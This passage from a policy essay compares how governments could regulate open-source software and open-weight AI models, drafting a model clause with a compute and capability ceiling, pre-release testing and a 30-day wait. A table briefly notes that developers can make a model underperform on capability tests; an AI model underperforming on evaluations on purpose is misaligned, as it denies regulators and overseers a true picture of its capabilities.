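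The letter's argument about defence has some support, since Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. But it is an argument against banning open weights, which neither the EU nor California does. A company can agree with nearly everything in the letter and still test its most capable models before publishing them.

### What travels from the European design

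Any legislature could adopt a monetisation test, which exempts people who give software away and earn nothing from it, because the test needs no European institutions. The legislature would have to decide which income counts, and the EU's two laws differ on this. California's revenue test is simpler to apply because a company already knows its revenue. But under that test, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors and sold almost nothing would face only the lighter duties.

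Other governments could copy duties on integrators even more easily, and several already have versions of them. China's 2021 rules on security flaws require a supplier that finds a flaw in an upstream component to notify the component's supplier immediately, much as the CRA will from December 2027. Under the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, companies that sell connected consumer devices must meet basic security requirements, such as having no universal default passwords, but volunteers whose code is used in those devices have no duties.

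A government without such a product law can set security requirements for the software it buys. The US Office of Management and Budget issued rules in 2022 and 2023 that required suppliers to attest that they had followed secure development practices before federal agencies used their software. Agencies needed no attestation for open-source software they downloaded for free. With this approach, a government doesn't have to define "placing on the market", but the requirements cover only the products it buys.

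The light role for foundations is easy to write into law, but it is useful only alongside full duties for manufacturers, because otherwise only foundations would have duties. A legislature that wants the role should stay close to the CRA's version. The Apache and Python foundations are American, but companies in Europe build on their software, so the foundations will probably need a steward's cybersecurity policy anyway. If a second country accepted the same policy, they would have almost no extra work, but slightly different duties in ten countries could take up much of a small foundation's time.

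Other governments could easily copy only part of the EU's limit on the open-source exemption. A compute threshold requires little more than a number and a duty to notify, but designating a capable model below the threshold requires officials who can test it. Even the EU's evaluation unit is small, and many governments have no one who can do this testing. They could use published results instead, which works better for open models than for closed ones because any institute can test the same weights and check another's findings.

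Some of the European system would be hard to reproduce. The CRA relies on the Blue Guide's account of commercial activity, the CE mark, and national authorities that can take products off the market. A country without these would have to define commercial supply in the law itself and give an existing regulator, such as a consumer agency, the power to enforce it. Large companies also do not want to lose access to the EU market. If a smaller country required every foreign laboratory to appoint a representative and submit a safety report, the laboratories might ignore the requirement.

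### A model clause

The following clause combines the parts that would work in other jurisdictions. It takes the ceiling from the AI Act, most of the monetisation test and the foundations' role from the CRA, and the 30-day period from the American order.

1. Anyone who publishes software or an AI model under an open-source licence without monetising it has no duties under this law, except under paragraphs 3, 5 and 6.
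2. Publishers monetise a work if people must pay or hand over personal data to use it, or if they reserve security fixes for those who pay. Donations, grants and optional services do not count.
3. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software or models meant for commercial use must publish a security policy, accept reports of flaws and cooperate with the regulator. The regulator may order corrections but not impose fines for breaches of this paragraph.
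4. A business that builds an open-source component or model into its product is responsible for the whole product. It must report flaws in the component to whoever maintains it.
5. Before publishing the weights of a model above the ceiling, the developer must test the model with its safeguards removed, send the results to the regulator and wait 30 days. This applies whatever the licence and whether or not the developer earns money.
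6. After publication, the developer must collect reports of misuse, publish warnings and report serious incidents that it learns about. It does not have to control copies held by others.
7. A model is above the ceiling if its training compute exceeds a set figure, or if the regulator finds that it could give substantial help with listed kinds of serious harm. The regulator must review the figure every year.

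Each paragraph involves a choice, and each option can fail in a different way.

| Choice | If the legislator goes one way | If it goes the other |
|---|---|---|
| Which income counts as monetisation | Counting all related income burdens small projects that sell support | Counting only payment for access lets a large company give away a product to sell its cloud services |
| Whether licences may ban dangerous uses | Allowing bans invites companies to present commercial restrictions as safety terms | Forbidding them makes a cautious developer lose the exemption |
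| How to measure the ceiling | Compute misses efficient and distilled models | Capability tests need skilled staff, and developers can make a model underperform |
| Where to set a compute figure | A low figure covers outdated, inefficient models | A high figure may cover no open model at all |
| Who answers for a modified model | Making every modifier responsible deters harmless fine-tuning | Leaving it to the original developer makes it answer for changes it cannot see |
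| What happens before release | A report alone may arrive when thousands of people have the weights | A waiting period delays harmless releases and may face a court challenge |

The clause uses both compute and capability to set the ceiling because they have different weaknesses. With a compute threshold, a developer knows early that it will have to run tests, while a capability finding can bring in a strong model below that threshold, such as GLM-5. The finding is of little use after publication, so a legislator could require developers to file a short notice before releasing any open model that beats the best existing ones on agreed tests. This would affect a few releases a year, but it would miss a specialised model, such as one for designing viruses, unless the tests covered its field.

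A government that sets a compute threshold is partly choosing whom to regulate. At California's threshold of 10^26, paragraph 5 would depend almost entirely on the regulator's findings. A government without an evaluator should therefore use the EU's lower threshold and let developers of outdated models apply to be released from the duties.

The waiting period is the largest departure from European law, which has none. It gives officials time to warn hospitals or software makers about what the model can do, but the clause does not let them forbid the release. Legislators who want that power, as the Senate negotiators do, would need to specify what evidence justifies a ban and how quickly a court must hear an appeal. Otherwise, officials who fear blame might block every capable model.

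The First Amendment may also limit what American legislators can require. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it protects source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether that protection extends to model weights, which people cannot read in the same way. If it does, even a 30-day wait could be an unlawful restraint on publication. A duty to test and disclose would be legally safer, though developers could also challenge that as compelled speech.

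The clause puts all the duties on the company that sells the baby monitor and none on the volunteer who wrote its video library. A foundation that maintains the library needs a security policy. A large company that gives away a small model and sells optional support is also exempt, which some legislators will find too generous. They could add California's revenue test, so that companies above a certain size must document even their free models. A wealthy donor who pays for a model above the ceiling must test it before giving it away, which closes the gap that the AI Act may leave for non-commercial publishers.

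The clause is least effective against a foreign laboratory that releases a model's weights without notice. The regulator can test the model after release and warn businesses about it. Paragraph 4 makes local companies that build on the model responsible for their own products, so most would have to take the warning seriously. People who download the model for private use would not have to. Only an agreement with the laboratory's own government could require a test before release.
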